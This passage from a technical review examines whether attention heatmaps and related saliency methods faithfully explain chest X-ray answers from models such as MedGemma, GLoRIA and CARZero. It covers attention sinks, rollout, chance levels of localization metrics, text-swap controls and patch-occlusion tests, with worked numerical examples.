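where $t$ is the last text position, $p$ an image token and $H$ the number of heads per layer. They arrange the 256 averages in a 16 × 16 grid and, to compare the map with radiologists' boxes, keep only the values above the 90th percentile. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies how medical models respond to reworded questions, uses the same layers and threshold. It enlarges the grid to the size of the film by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. It calls these layers cross-attention, but MedGemma's image tokens are in the same sequence as the words, so the weights are the ones defined above.

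Every step involves a choice that changes the map. Starting from the last text token makes sense because the model produces the first word of its answer there. In a chat model, however, this token is usually a formatting marker, and starting from the word "cardiomegaly" would give a different map. *PSF-Med* uses layers 10 to 20, on the grounds that text and image mix most strongly there. In earlier layers, each image token corresponds more closely to its own patch, but the model has processed the question less. Averaging over heads gives a head that hardly uses the image the same weight as one that specializes in it.

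The grid also has to line up with the film. If a developer pads the film to a square for the model, then stretches the grid over the original film without removing the padding, the hot spots will shift. Interpolation then turns the coarse squares into smooth blobs whose edges look much more precise than the data.

The threshold can be the most misleading step. A 90th-percentile threshold marks about 26 of the 256 tokens as hot even if all the weights are almost equal. Stretching the colour scale so that the highest value is always red has a similar effect, and it also hides how much total weight the image received. A position with 2% of its weight on the image can produce the same map as one with 80%, so developers should publish this total with the map.

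### A patch with a high weight can contribute nothing

Suppose a film has only four patches, the model has one attention head, and the score for Yes changes in proportion to what the head copies. Each patch then contributes to the score its attention weight multiplied by its effect per unit of weight.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on the Yes score per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
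| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The attention map would show patch 1 in red and the other three in the same pale colour, even though patch 1 contributes nothing to the answer. Patch 2 supplies most of the support for Yes, and patch 4 is evidence against it. The map can't show evidence against an answer, because attention weights are never negative.

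A patch can have no effect because $x_jW_{OV}$ is close to zero, or because the later layers don't use for this answer what the head copied. Nearly the same attention weights can also accompany opposite outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a text-only example in which a language model was told not to use a certain word. Where most of the failures occurred, the model put 1.1% of its attention on the forbidden word when it failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. It put 0.6% on the words "Do not" in both cases.

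### Other ways the weights mislead

Because the weights sum to one, each weight measures how strongly a position matches only relative to the other positions. Adding the same number to every score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ leaves all the weights unchanged, so a film with many strong matches can produce the same map as a film with none, and even a black image produces a map.

The sum also makes it harder to test a patch by removing it. If patch 1 is removed from the example and the other weights grow to a third each, the Yes score rises from 0.20 to 0.67. Patch 1 contributed nothing to the score, but its presence reduced the weight on the other patches.

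A second problem is that information from different tokens mixes as it passes through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer network to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured the importance of each word by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how the prediction changed. The rank correlation between attention and importance was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the higher layers, each position contained information from much of the sentence, and the attention weights were nearly uniform.

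MedGemma's image tokens also mix information with each other, so an attention weight in layer 15 applies to everything a token contains by that point. The map, however, assigns that weight to the image patch where the token started.

Some tokens, called attention sinks, also attract a lot of weight while carrying almost no content. In language models they include punctuation and the start-of-text marker. Kang and colleagues found visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general-purpose model. The same few patches, mostly in the background, received high weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their vectors had extreme values in the same few entries as the vector of the start-of-text marker, so they can be detected this way. Blocking the text positions from drawing on these tokens hardly affected the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably.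 The sinks also added much less to the text positions than other image tokens did, measured by the length of $\alpha_{ij}x_jW_{OV}$.

Why sinks form is still unclear. One plausible reason is that a head must put its attention weight somewhere even when it needs no information from other tokens, and putting it on a token that carries little information does no harm. These experiments used everyday photographs. On a chest film, a sink might fall in a dark corner, where a reader could mistake it for a shortcut such as a hospital's marker. A second map for an unrelated word helps to tell them apart, because a sink stays hot regardless of the word. But a marker could also stay hot if the model uses it for every question, so blocking the token and checking whether the answer changes is a more informative test.

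Heads also have different functions, so an average over heads combines weights that do very different things. Kang and colleagues moved weight from the sinks to other image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they did this only in heads that draw on image content, accuracy on a test about objects in photographs rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. The model could no longer produce answers and scored zero when they did it in all heads.

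Image information can also reach the answer through the words of the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token comes to represent the whole sentence. Suppose that in layer 8 the token "cardiomegaly" puts 0.5 of its attention weight on the heart, and that in layer 15 the last token puts 0.4 on "cardiomegaly" and 0.02 directly on the heart. The indirect route then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, ten times the direct one, but a map made from the last token in layer 15 shows only the 0.02. A model can therefore depend on the heart even when its attention map is nearly blank there.

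### Methods that try to do better

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, follows the weights through all the layers. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix $W$ and combines this with the identity matrix $I$, because each position also keeps its own vector. It then multiplies the results:

$$R=A_LA_{L-1}\cdots A_1,\qquad A_\ell=0.5\,W_\ell+0.5\,I$$

Each row of $R$ gives the share that one position received from every input token, directly or indirectly. In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word importance from 0.29 to 0.71. It had almost no benefit on a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, where the correlation with a different, gradient-based importance measure was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

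Rollout still leaves out $W_{OV}$, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout's "information flow" only approximates how the model's internal vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. For a yes-or-no radiology question, it therefore can't separate evidence for Yes from evidence for No.

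Models that generate text pose a further problem for rollout, because each text position can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema expected this to bias rollout towards the earliest tokens. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model and instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the same restriction.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, which is how much the score changes per unit of added weight. In the four-patch example, this gives exactly the contributions in the last column. In a real model, the score doesn't depend linearly on the weights, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Many versions also set negative values to zero, which would hide patch 4's negative contribution. *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to rollout by using them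 to weight the attention heads.

Relevance propagation carries such scores through the layers. In Chefer, Gur and Wolf's version, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), the relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each self-attention layer updates it to $R+\bar A R$. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes $\bar A$ as attention multiplied by its gradient, with negative values set to zero, averaged over heads. The resulting map depends on the answer and includes influence that passes through other tokens, but it only approximates what drove the answer.

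Grad-CAM uses gradients rather than attention. It takes the grid of features in a late layer of an image network, weights each feature by the average gradient of the answer's score, sums the weighted features and keeps only the positive values. Sadanandan and Behzadan use it on two conventional chest X-ray classifiers as controls in their tests.

Integrated gradients compares the film $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often a black one. It averages the gradient of the score $F$ over a gradual change from one to the other:

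$$\text{IG}_p=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+s(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,ds$$

Here $p$ is a pixel and $s$ runs from the baseline (0) to the film (1). The pixel scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the whole difference in output between the film and the baseline. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, which is a problem when the finding is a pneumothorax, because air looks dark on a chest film.

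In some CLIP-style models, the similarity map is less closely related to the overall score than it is in BioViL. OpenAI's CLIP models with transformer encoders take the whole-image vector from a separate summary token instead of averaging over the grid, so a similarity map doesn't break down their score in the same way.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) claimed that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged part of their argument in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The dispute mainly concerned text classifiers built on an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, with a single attention layer on top.

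Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. These two agreed well with each other but not with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this test convincing. But a low correlation is hard to interpret by itself, because *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods in general are prone to disagreement. When two methods disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The agreement between the gradient and deletion measures is some reason to suspect attention.

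In their second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily and concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search treated the weights as separate from the network that computes them, and chose new weights for each text independently. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine 179 weights into the same score. They also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

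The objection is fair, but the test still shows that the prediction can change little when the attention weights change. This may be partly because each LSTM vector also contains information from neighbouring words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, and they retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. They also gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. Finally, they trained a complete "adversary" model to match the original's predictions while using different attention. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

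| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
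| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The equal-weights test shows whether the model needs attention for the task. On two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than one point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets because attention can't explain much if the model doesn't need it. The retraining test shows how much attention maps normally differ between training runs. For texts labeled negative for diabetes, they already differed a lot, so the large differences Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

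The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task. But this result doesn't show which words the LSTM used for a particular text.

The most direct test of faithfulness is the adversary, a model trained to make similar predictions to the original model with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter could train adversaries whose attention clearly differed, although the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search. On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple model than the original model's weights.

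The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they caution against relying on attention for the one faithful account. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested attention differently, by setting some of the weights to zero, rescaling the rest and checking the effect on the output. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that attention multiplied by its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

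A vision-language model is a harder case than these classifiers because it has dozens of attention layers, each with many heads, but the equal-weights test would still be easy to apply. If the model gives the same answer when its text positions spread their image weight evenly over the film, its attention map does not explain that answer.

### The best case for attention maps

The average over heads may simply be the wrong map. In their paper on a few attention heads, Kang and colleagues looked for single heads that consistently highlight the object a phrase describes. They ran 1,000 pairs of everyday photographs and phrases through each of ten models. For each pair, they kept the heads that put enough weight on the image (at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and noted the ten with the most compact maps. To measure compactness, they marked the values above the map's mean, found the connected regions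 and calculated the spatial entropy

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is region $i$'s share of the marked area. A single blob scores zero, and scattered specks score high. The three heads that made the list most often became the model's localization heads.

Kang and colleagues then smoothed and added the three maps and drew a box around the area of high attention. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, this box matched the reference box for 87.2% of the phrases in a standard test, meaning that the two boxes' overlap was more than half of their combined area. Shikra-13B, a model fine-tuned to produce boxes, scored 87.8%, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%. Some attention heads therefore carry accurate information about location, which the usual average obscures.

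When Kang and colleagues picked the most compact heads separately for each image instead of using a fixed set, the score fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. A developer who picks the neatest map for each patient is doing something similar and should expect worse maps than a fixed set would give.

These tests measure whether a head finds the object, but the answer may not depend on that head. A head that finds the heart when the question contains "cardiomegaly" could highlight a normal heart just as well as an enlarged one. Switching off the three heads, then comparing the effect with switching off three others, would test whether the answer depends on them. Because the method selects heads with compact maps, it may also transfer poorly to findings such as edema, which often spread over both lungs.

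MATEX combines several signals and adds anatomical knowledge. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, apply it to a general CLIP model that scores how well a chest film matches a phrase from a report. Their map is

$$A=0.5\,G+0.2\,F+\lambda_c\,(C\odot G)+0.2\,(M\odot G)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication patch by patch. $G$ is a map of the gradients of the matching score, and $F$ adds up the attention maps of all layers, with more weight on later ones. $C$ reduces patches whose attention varies between layers, and $\lambda_c$ is usually 0.3 to 0.4. $M$ raises the scores in whatever zone the phrase mentions, such as the left lower lung.

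The consistency term, $C = 1/(1+\sigma)$, probably has little effect. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a patch's attention across layers. This CLIP model normally divides an image into 49 patches, so the average weight is about 0.02 and $\sigma$ is likely to be similarly small. Unless the software rescales the attention first, $C$ is close to 1 for almost every patch.

The anatomical term has a larger effect. At the strongest setting Imran and colleagues tried, and with $\lambda_c$ at 0.3, it raises the gradient part of the score by up to half in the middle of the named zone. In their example, a report mentions the left lower lung while the raw map highlights the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. MATEX then shifts the map towards the lung, which they present as an improvement. But if the model did use the mediastinum, the raw map was correct, and the shift hides the model's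 mistake from the radiologist.

The zones also appear to be mirrored. "Right apex" covers the right half of the image, although a standard frontal film shows the patient's right lung on the left of the image.

MATEX's measured gains over M2IB, the strongest competitor, are small. On MS-CXR, removing the pixels with low scores raised the model's confidence by 47.55% with MATEX and 45.92% with M2IB. On a test that retrains the model after masking the highlighted regions, MATEX scored slightly lower, at 37.9 against 38.7. A third measure is hard to interpret because its definition seems to be reversed. A small loss of confidence after masking the highlighted pixels counts as a sign that those pixels were essential. Imran and colleagues also list localization accuracy as a measure, but their tables contain no figures for it.

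### Whether better-looking maps are more faithful

Smoothing, choosing compact attention heads and adding anatomical information can all make a map look better without changing the model, so they can't make its answers depend more on the highlighted region. They could still make the map more faithful if they removed noise and revealed the region the model already used, but checking this requires a separate test.

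Sadanandan and Behzadan found that fine-tuning MedGemma, which changes the model itself, made its attention maps agree better with radiologists but no more faithful to what drove its answers. The share of maps whose hottest point fell inside the radiologist's outline rose from 7.2% to 42.9%. The rank correlation between attention and the effect of hiding each patch was −0.098 before full fine-tuning and −0.168 after. These two measurements come from different collections of films, so they don't show what happened on any single image. On a third collection, the correlation was close to zero both before and after. A developer who reports that a new model's maps agree better with radiologists should therefore also hide the highlighted patches on the same films and report whether the answers change.

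## Comparing a heatmap with what radiologists marked

Developers usually support the claim that a heatmap agrees with radiologists by citing a localization score, which compares the map with the region radiologists marked on each film. Most of these scores depend heavily on how much of the film the mark covers, so a score of 40% can be excellent or no better than chance.

### The measures and their chance levels

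The simplest measure is the share of the map's heat that falls inside the mark. A map that puts 20% of its heat inside a mark covering 5% of the image puts four times as much there as a map that spreads its heat evenly. A map that puts 40% of its heat inside a mark covering 40% of the image does no better than an even map, although its score is twice the first map's.

The pointing game uses only the hottest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the mark. A random point hits with a probability equal to the mark's share of the image, so the chance levels are again 5% and 40%.

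Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold that divides the map into highlighted and other pixels. If $B$ is the highlighted area and $R$ the marked region,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|},\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|B\cap R|}{|B|+|R|}$$

Dice, a similar measure, gives higher numbers for the same overlap. IoU has a chance level and also a maximum, which is below 100% when the map and the mark differ in size. A map that highlights 10% of the film can't score above 25% against a mark that covers 40%, however well it is placed.

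Pixel average precision ranks the pixels from hottest to coldest. For each marked pixel, it computes the share of pixels ranked at or above it that lie inside the mark, then averages these shares. Pixel AUROC is the probability that a random marked pixel is hotter than a random unmarked one, and its chance level is 50% for a mark of any size.

| Measure | Chance level, mark covers 5% | Chance level, mark covers 40% |
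|---|---|---|
| Share of heat inside the mark | 5% | 40% |
| Pointing game | 5% | 40% |
| Pixel average precision | about 5% | about 40% |
| IoU, random 10% of the film highlighted | about 3% | about 9% |
| IoU, whole film highlighted | 5% | 40% |
| Pixel AUROC | 50% | 50% |
| Pixels that agree, nothing highlighted | 95% | 60% |

The last row matters because some papers count every pixel on which the map and the mark agree, including the background. *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, 2026) reports 94.72% agreement on VinDr-CXR for a transformer image classifier and 88.07% for a conventional one, and concludes that the transformer's attention is not misplaced. But the paper's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity figures imply that about two thirds of the test films were healthy, and a blank map agrees perfectly with a film that has no marks. Blank maps for every film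 would therefore score above 94.72% unless the marks covered more than about 16% of the average diseased film. The paper also used attention rollout for one classifier and occlusion for the other, so its comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method.

### Controls for position and text

These chance levels assume that a finding could be anywhere on the film. A map with the same central blob for every patient would therefore score far above chance on cardiomegaly.

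Moving the radiologist's mark elsewhere on the same film, without resizing it, shows how much of the heatmap's score depends on the mark's position. If the score hardly falls, the map is probably too diffuse to locate anything. A stricter control is to use a mark from another patient with the same finding, because the central blob would score just as well on that mark. When a film has several findings, shuffling their marks tests whether the map for each finding differs from the others.

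The remaining control keeps the same film and radiologist's mark but generates the map from different text. It matters most for a vision-language model, whose map is supposed to show where the model found what the text describes.

### The text-swap test

In *That's the Wrong Lung!*, McInerney, Young and colleagues (2022) applied several of these controls to GLoRIA, a model that matches chest X-rays with report sentences. GLoRIA computes attention weights over areas of the X-ray for each word in a sentence, and the heatmap is the average of these weights over the words. The test X-rays came from a set of 1,000 in Chest ImaGenome with manually checked annotations. These annotations link each sentence to boxes around the anatomy it mentions.

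On the original sentences, GLoRIA's pixel AUROC was 69.1% and its average precision 51.7%. These look respectable, but they don't show whether the map depends on the sentence. McInerney and colleagues therefore made four changes and measured how far the AUROC fell after each:

- They swapped "left" and "right" in the sentence and kept the original box. They focused on sentences about one side of the chest, where the AUROC had been 65.5%.
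- They shuffled the boxes among the sentences of the same report.
- They replaced the sentence with a random one from the rest of the dataset.
- They replaced the box with a random one from the dataset.

If the map depended on the text, all four changes should have lowered the score substantially, but only the random boxes did. Swapping left and right barely changed it, and even an unrelated sentence made almost no difference. GLoRIA's maps therefore depended mainly on the film and very little on the sentence.

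The left–right swap alone would be weaker evidence. A map that doesn't change after the swap does not depend on the word "left", but it may still depend on the rest of the sentence. Suppose a film shows fluid only around the left lung and the altered sentence mentions fluid on the right. A model could reasonably keep highlighting the fluid on the left because of the word "fluid". The results with random sentences make that explanation unlikely for GLoRIA.

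A radiologist who rated GLoRIA's maps on a five-point scale gave them an average of 3.1 for covering the relevant region, 1.8 for precision and 1.7 for being intuitive. Yet GLoRIA's overall matching score was higher for a film's correct sentence than for a random one 70.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model can therefore use the text to match sentences to films even when its map barely responds to the text.

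McInerney and colleagues then retrained the model on films from MIMIC-CXR and tried several changes. The radiologist had noticed that wrong maps often highlighted edges and corners. In one version, they added an extra vector that the words could attend to instead of the film when a sentence describes nothing in particular. In another, they fine-tuned the attention on 30 films with boxes.

| Model | Pixel AUROC | Average precision | Correct sentence chosen |
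|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 55.8% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Retrained, extra vector | 57.0% | 41.8% | 81.9% |
| Retrained, 30 films with boxes | 63.9% | 52.8% | 79.6% |
| Retrained on random sentences | 38.9% | 30.6% | 51.3% |

The last row is a useful baseline because its model was trained on random pairs of films and sentences, so it couldn't learn what the words refer to. The model still reached an average precision of 30.6%, probably because the boxes are large. An annotation can include the whole lung when the sentence mentions only part of it.

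The 30 films produced the largest response to the left–right swap, followed by the extra vector. But the radiologist rated the maps from the extra-vector model as the most precise and intuitive, although its AUROC was only slightly above that of the plain retrained model. For that model, average precision barely correlated with how intuitive the radiologist found a map, and IoU with the hottest 10% of pixels highlighted correlated most strongly of the automatic measures. These ratings come from one radiologist and 50 cases, so they are a weak basis for choosing a measure, but they show that a developer could improve a localization score without making the maps more useful to a reader.

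The text swap is easy to run on any model because a developer can compare the two maps without any marks from radiologists. Passing the test isn't enough to show that a map explains the answer, since the map can move with the word "left" while the answer depends on something else.

### Large and small findings

Researchers made similar comparisons for image classifiers before vision-language models became common. Arun and colleagues (2021) assessed whether saliency maps, which are heatmaps of what supposedly mattered to a classifier, could be trusted to localize abnormalities in medical images. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared such maps with radiologists' outlines in the CheXlocalize benchmark. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this comparison revealed large gaps between the two. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) still uses the CheXlocalize outlines to evaluate a classifier,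 which it trains on 223,414 chest films without location labels. It compares the classifier's maps, and those from Grad-CAM and two related methods, with the outlines.

Luo and colleagues extended the comparison to seven CLIP-style models, using 12,601 cases with 36 findings from seven datasets. Five models learned from chest films and reports, while the other two, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, are not specific to chest films. Depending on the model, the map shows either attention weights or similarity to the name of the finding. For IoU and Dice, Luo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and reported the best result.

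The benchmark doesn't give chance levels, but its scores on the two datasets with a single common finding seem to contain them:

| Model | Pneumonia, pointing game | Pneumonia, best IoU | Pneumothorax, pointing game | Pneumothorax, best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.4% | 11.97% | 0.5% | 1.64% |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6% | 11.97% | 1.0% | 1.64% |
| MAVL | 29.3% | 11.94% | 2.8% | 2.25% |
| MedKLIP | 42.8% | 21.25% | 1.6% | 2.00% |
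| KAD | 70.1% | 28.05% | 2.5% | 2.20% |
| DeViDe | 70.8% | 26.48% | 3.4% | 2.33% |
| CARZero | 83.7% | 36.45% | 5.6% | 2.79% |

CLIP and BiomedCLIP have the same best IoU for each finding, probably because the best threshold for both models was close to zero, which highlights the whole film. In that case, the IoU is the mark's share of the film, so the average mark covers about 12% of the film for pneumonia and 1.6% for pneumothorax. These percentages are also the chance levels for the pointing game.

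By this estimate, CARZero hits pneumonia about seven times as often as chance and pneumothorax about 3.4 times as often. Beating chance shows that its maps contain some information about where a pneumothorax is, but their hottest point still misses it about 94% of the time, so a radiologist could not rely on them.

The shape of the marks also affects the result. CARZero's hit rate for pneumothorax was 5.6% and 18.2% on the two datasets with outlines, but 33% to 43% on the three with boxes. A pneumothorax is often a thin rim, so a box around it also includes a lot of lung. The datasets also cover different patients, and some of these figures come from very few films, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from.

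Hit rates were highest for large, well-defined findings. On ChestX-ray14, CARZero's hit rate was 99.3% for cardiomegaly and 24.1% for nodules. Part of that gap comes from the heart's size and fixed position, since BiomedCLIP also did better on cardiomegaly (42.5%) than on nodules (0%). On CheXlocalize, CARZero's hit rate was 86.6% for cardiomegaly and 35.1% for edema, which is typically diffuse.

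Across the seven models, accuracy in recognizing findings correlated closely with accuracy in the pointing game ($R^2=0.92$). Luo and colleagues take this to mean that better classification often leads to better localization. However, seven models is a small sample, and training on chest films is likely to improve a model's performance on both tasks. The relationship also did not hold for individual findings. On VinDr-CXR, models classified pneumothorax, calcification and nodules well, but CARZero's hit rates for them were only 33%, 26% and 38%.

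The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. Moving from a fixed threshold of 0.5 to the best one raised DeViDe's Dice score by 11.8 points and BiomedCLIP's by 0.4. Searching for the best threshold on the test films inflates the score, so developers should choose it on separate films.

### Medical images against everyday photographs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, tested models that generate text. Their dataset, VGMED, has 13,962 pairs of a medical image and a box around a structure, taken from more than 40 public datasets that include CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray. Each pair has two questions, one about whether the structure is present and one about a visible property such as its size or shape. The questions are meant to require looking at the box but little medical knowledge, and three clinicians helped design and check them. For comparison, Liu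 and colleagues took the same number of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and generated questions about them in a similar way.

They made the maps from the last text token, averaged over the heads in each layer, and normalized them with a map for the prompt "Write a general description of the image." This reduces the influence of patches that are hot whatever the question, such as attention sinks. Their main score, the attention ratio, has the chance level built in:

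$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\text{share of heat inside the box}}{\text{share of the image inside the box}}$$

The two maps in the opening example would score 4 and 1.

All eight medical models had lower ratios on medical images than on photographs across most layers. LLaVA-1.5, a general model, showed the same drop on medical images, while the medical models did well on photographs. Replacing one model's image encoder with BiomedCLIP's did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to medical images.

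Box size could explain part of the difference. A box that covers 40% of an image limits the ratio to 2.5, while one that covers 5% allows up to 20. The photographs were drawn at random, so their boxes may differ in size from the medical ones. Liu and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the map is from heat spread evenly over the box. This measure also depends on box size, since a map spread evenly over the whole image scores 3.0 against a 5% box and 0.9 against a 40% box. Comparing boxes of similar size would show how much this matters.

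Every question about presence names a structure that is in the image, so the right answer is always Yes. Some maps may therefore score badly because the model doesn't use the image, rather than because it fails to find the right place. A swap test could distinguish between these two causes.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction, VGRefine, which needs no further training. It averages the maps of the 20 attention heads that agree best with the boxes on COCO photographs. Then, in layer 16, it blocks the question's tokens from attending to the half of the image tokens with the lowest average attention. Applied to HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2% on VQA-RAD, from 60.7% to 67.6% on PathVQA, and from 65.3% to 68.4% on average over four benchmarks. On the X-ray questions of another benchmark, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.2%.

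They argue that the gains are so consistent that poor visual grounding must have been holding the model back. Their own variations make this less certain, because average accuracy was almost the same whether they discarded the coolest 30% of tokens (68.22%) or the coolest 90% (68.20%). If the benefit came from directing the model to the right region, the size of that region should matter more. Perhaps it matters little because the model can still collect information from the whole image in other layers, or perhaps blocking tokens in layer 16 helps for some unrelated reason. Blocking the same number of random tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

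Five clinicians compared the maps from before and after the correction on 20 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the corrected map 76% of the time and described the corrected maps as less noisy. This is good evidence that the correction made the maps more plausible, but the clinicians had no way to judge whether the maps were faithful.

### A favourable case

Attention maps have a stronger claim when the attention feeds the output directly. RayDINO, from Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, is an image encoder that learned from about 840,000 chest films without reports or labels. It is not a vision-language model. To detect a finding, a small classifier combines the encoder's patch vectors $x_j$ into a weighted sum,

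$$z=\sum_j a_jx_j$$

and computes the answer from $z$ in one or two layers. The map shows the weights $a_j$. A patch with a weight of zero adds nothing to $z$, and no later layers can fetch its information by another route, as they can in MedGemma.

For the pointing test, Moutakanni and colleagues trained a separate classifier with one attention head for each finding in VinDr-CXR, using only labels for whole films. They counted a hit if at least half of the hottest patch lay inside the radiologist's box. RayDINO's average hit rate over 20 findings was 52.7% (95% interval 44.8% to 59.8%), compared with 42.5% for UniChest, the best competitor. RayDINO was significantly better on five findings and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 14. CARZero's 39.1% on the same dataset is not directly comparable, because CARZero was not trained on that dataset's labels.

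Even here, the map only partly explains the answer, because the patch vectors mix information and a high weight doesn't guarantee an effect. Moutakanni and colleagues also tried averaging in place of attention when they tuned their classifiers. Reporting how well those versions performed would show whether the attention weights matter to the result. They separately connected RayDINO to a Llama 2 language model to write reports, but the pointing results don't apply to those reports because the language model adds many layers of its own.

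### What agreement can show

If a map is meant to direct a radiologist's eye to a finding, agreement with the radiologists' marks is the right measure. The map is then a detector, and it can be useful even if the model based its answer on something else. The hit rate should be reported for each finding, alongside the rate expected by chance and how often the map highlights something on healthy films, which the pointing game does not measure.

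Using the same map to explain the answer requires other evidence. A high score suggests only that the explanation is plausible, and even a map that also passes the text swap may highlight a region the answer doesn't depend on. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan's fine-tuned MedGemma scored much better in the pointing game without becoming more faithful.

A low score is just as ambiguous. CARZero's poor hit rate for pneumothorax could mean that its maps are wrong, or that they faithfully show the model relying on chest tubes, the shortcut Boecking and colleagues warned about. The marks are also imperfect, since radiologists often disagree about where a finding begins and ends.

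Splitting the films by whether they show a chest tube would help explain the low score. If the model detects pneumothorax much less often in films without a tube, and its maps highlight the tube in films with one, the fault is probably in the model rather than the map.

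## Testing whether the highlighted region drove the answer

If the highlighted region drove the answer, hiding it should change the answer or at least lower the model's confidence in it. Some researchers test this by covering parts of the image and comparing the effects with the heatmap. Others use an image generator to replace the finding with healthy-looking tissue.

### Hiding one patch at a time

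Sadanandan and Behzadan fill one square of the film with mid-grey, run the model again and record how much the answer margin shrinks. The margin is how far the score of the model's answer lies above the score of the other answer. MedGemma's image tokens form a 16 × 16 grid, so they repeat this for 256 squares. For patch $p$, the shift is

$$\delta_p=m_{\text{original}}-m_{p\text{ hidden}}$$

A positive shift means that the patch supported the answer, and a negative shift means that it counted against it. The 256 shifts form a causal map, which they compare with the heatmap using Spearman's rank correlation. When no values are tied, this is

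$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_p$ is the difference between patch $p$'s ranks in the two maps and $n$ is the number of patches. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and reversed ones give −1.

Suppose a film has only five patches, and a model answers Yes to "Is there cardiomegaly?" with a margin of 2.0.

| Patch | Attention | Margin when hidden | Shift | Rank by attention | Rank by shift |
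|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.40 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Upper lung | 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heart, left border | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Heart, right border | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Neck | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so $\rho=1-168/120=-0.4$. The attention map fails here because the corner gets the most attention, while the right border of the heart, which matters most, gets little.

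If the sign of the shifts is ignored, the corner becomes the third most important patch and the correlation rises to +0.1. Attention weights are never negative, so ignoring the sign is arguably a fairer test of an attention map. But a reader who takes red to mean "this supports the answer" needs the signed version. Sadanandan and Behzadan report both versions.

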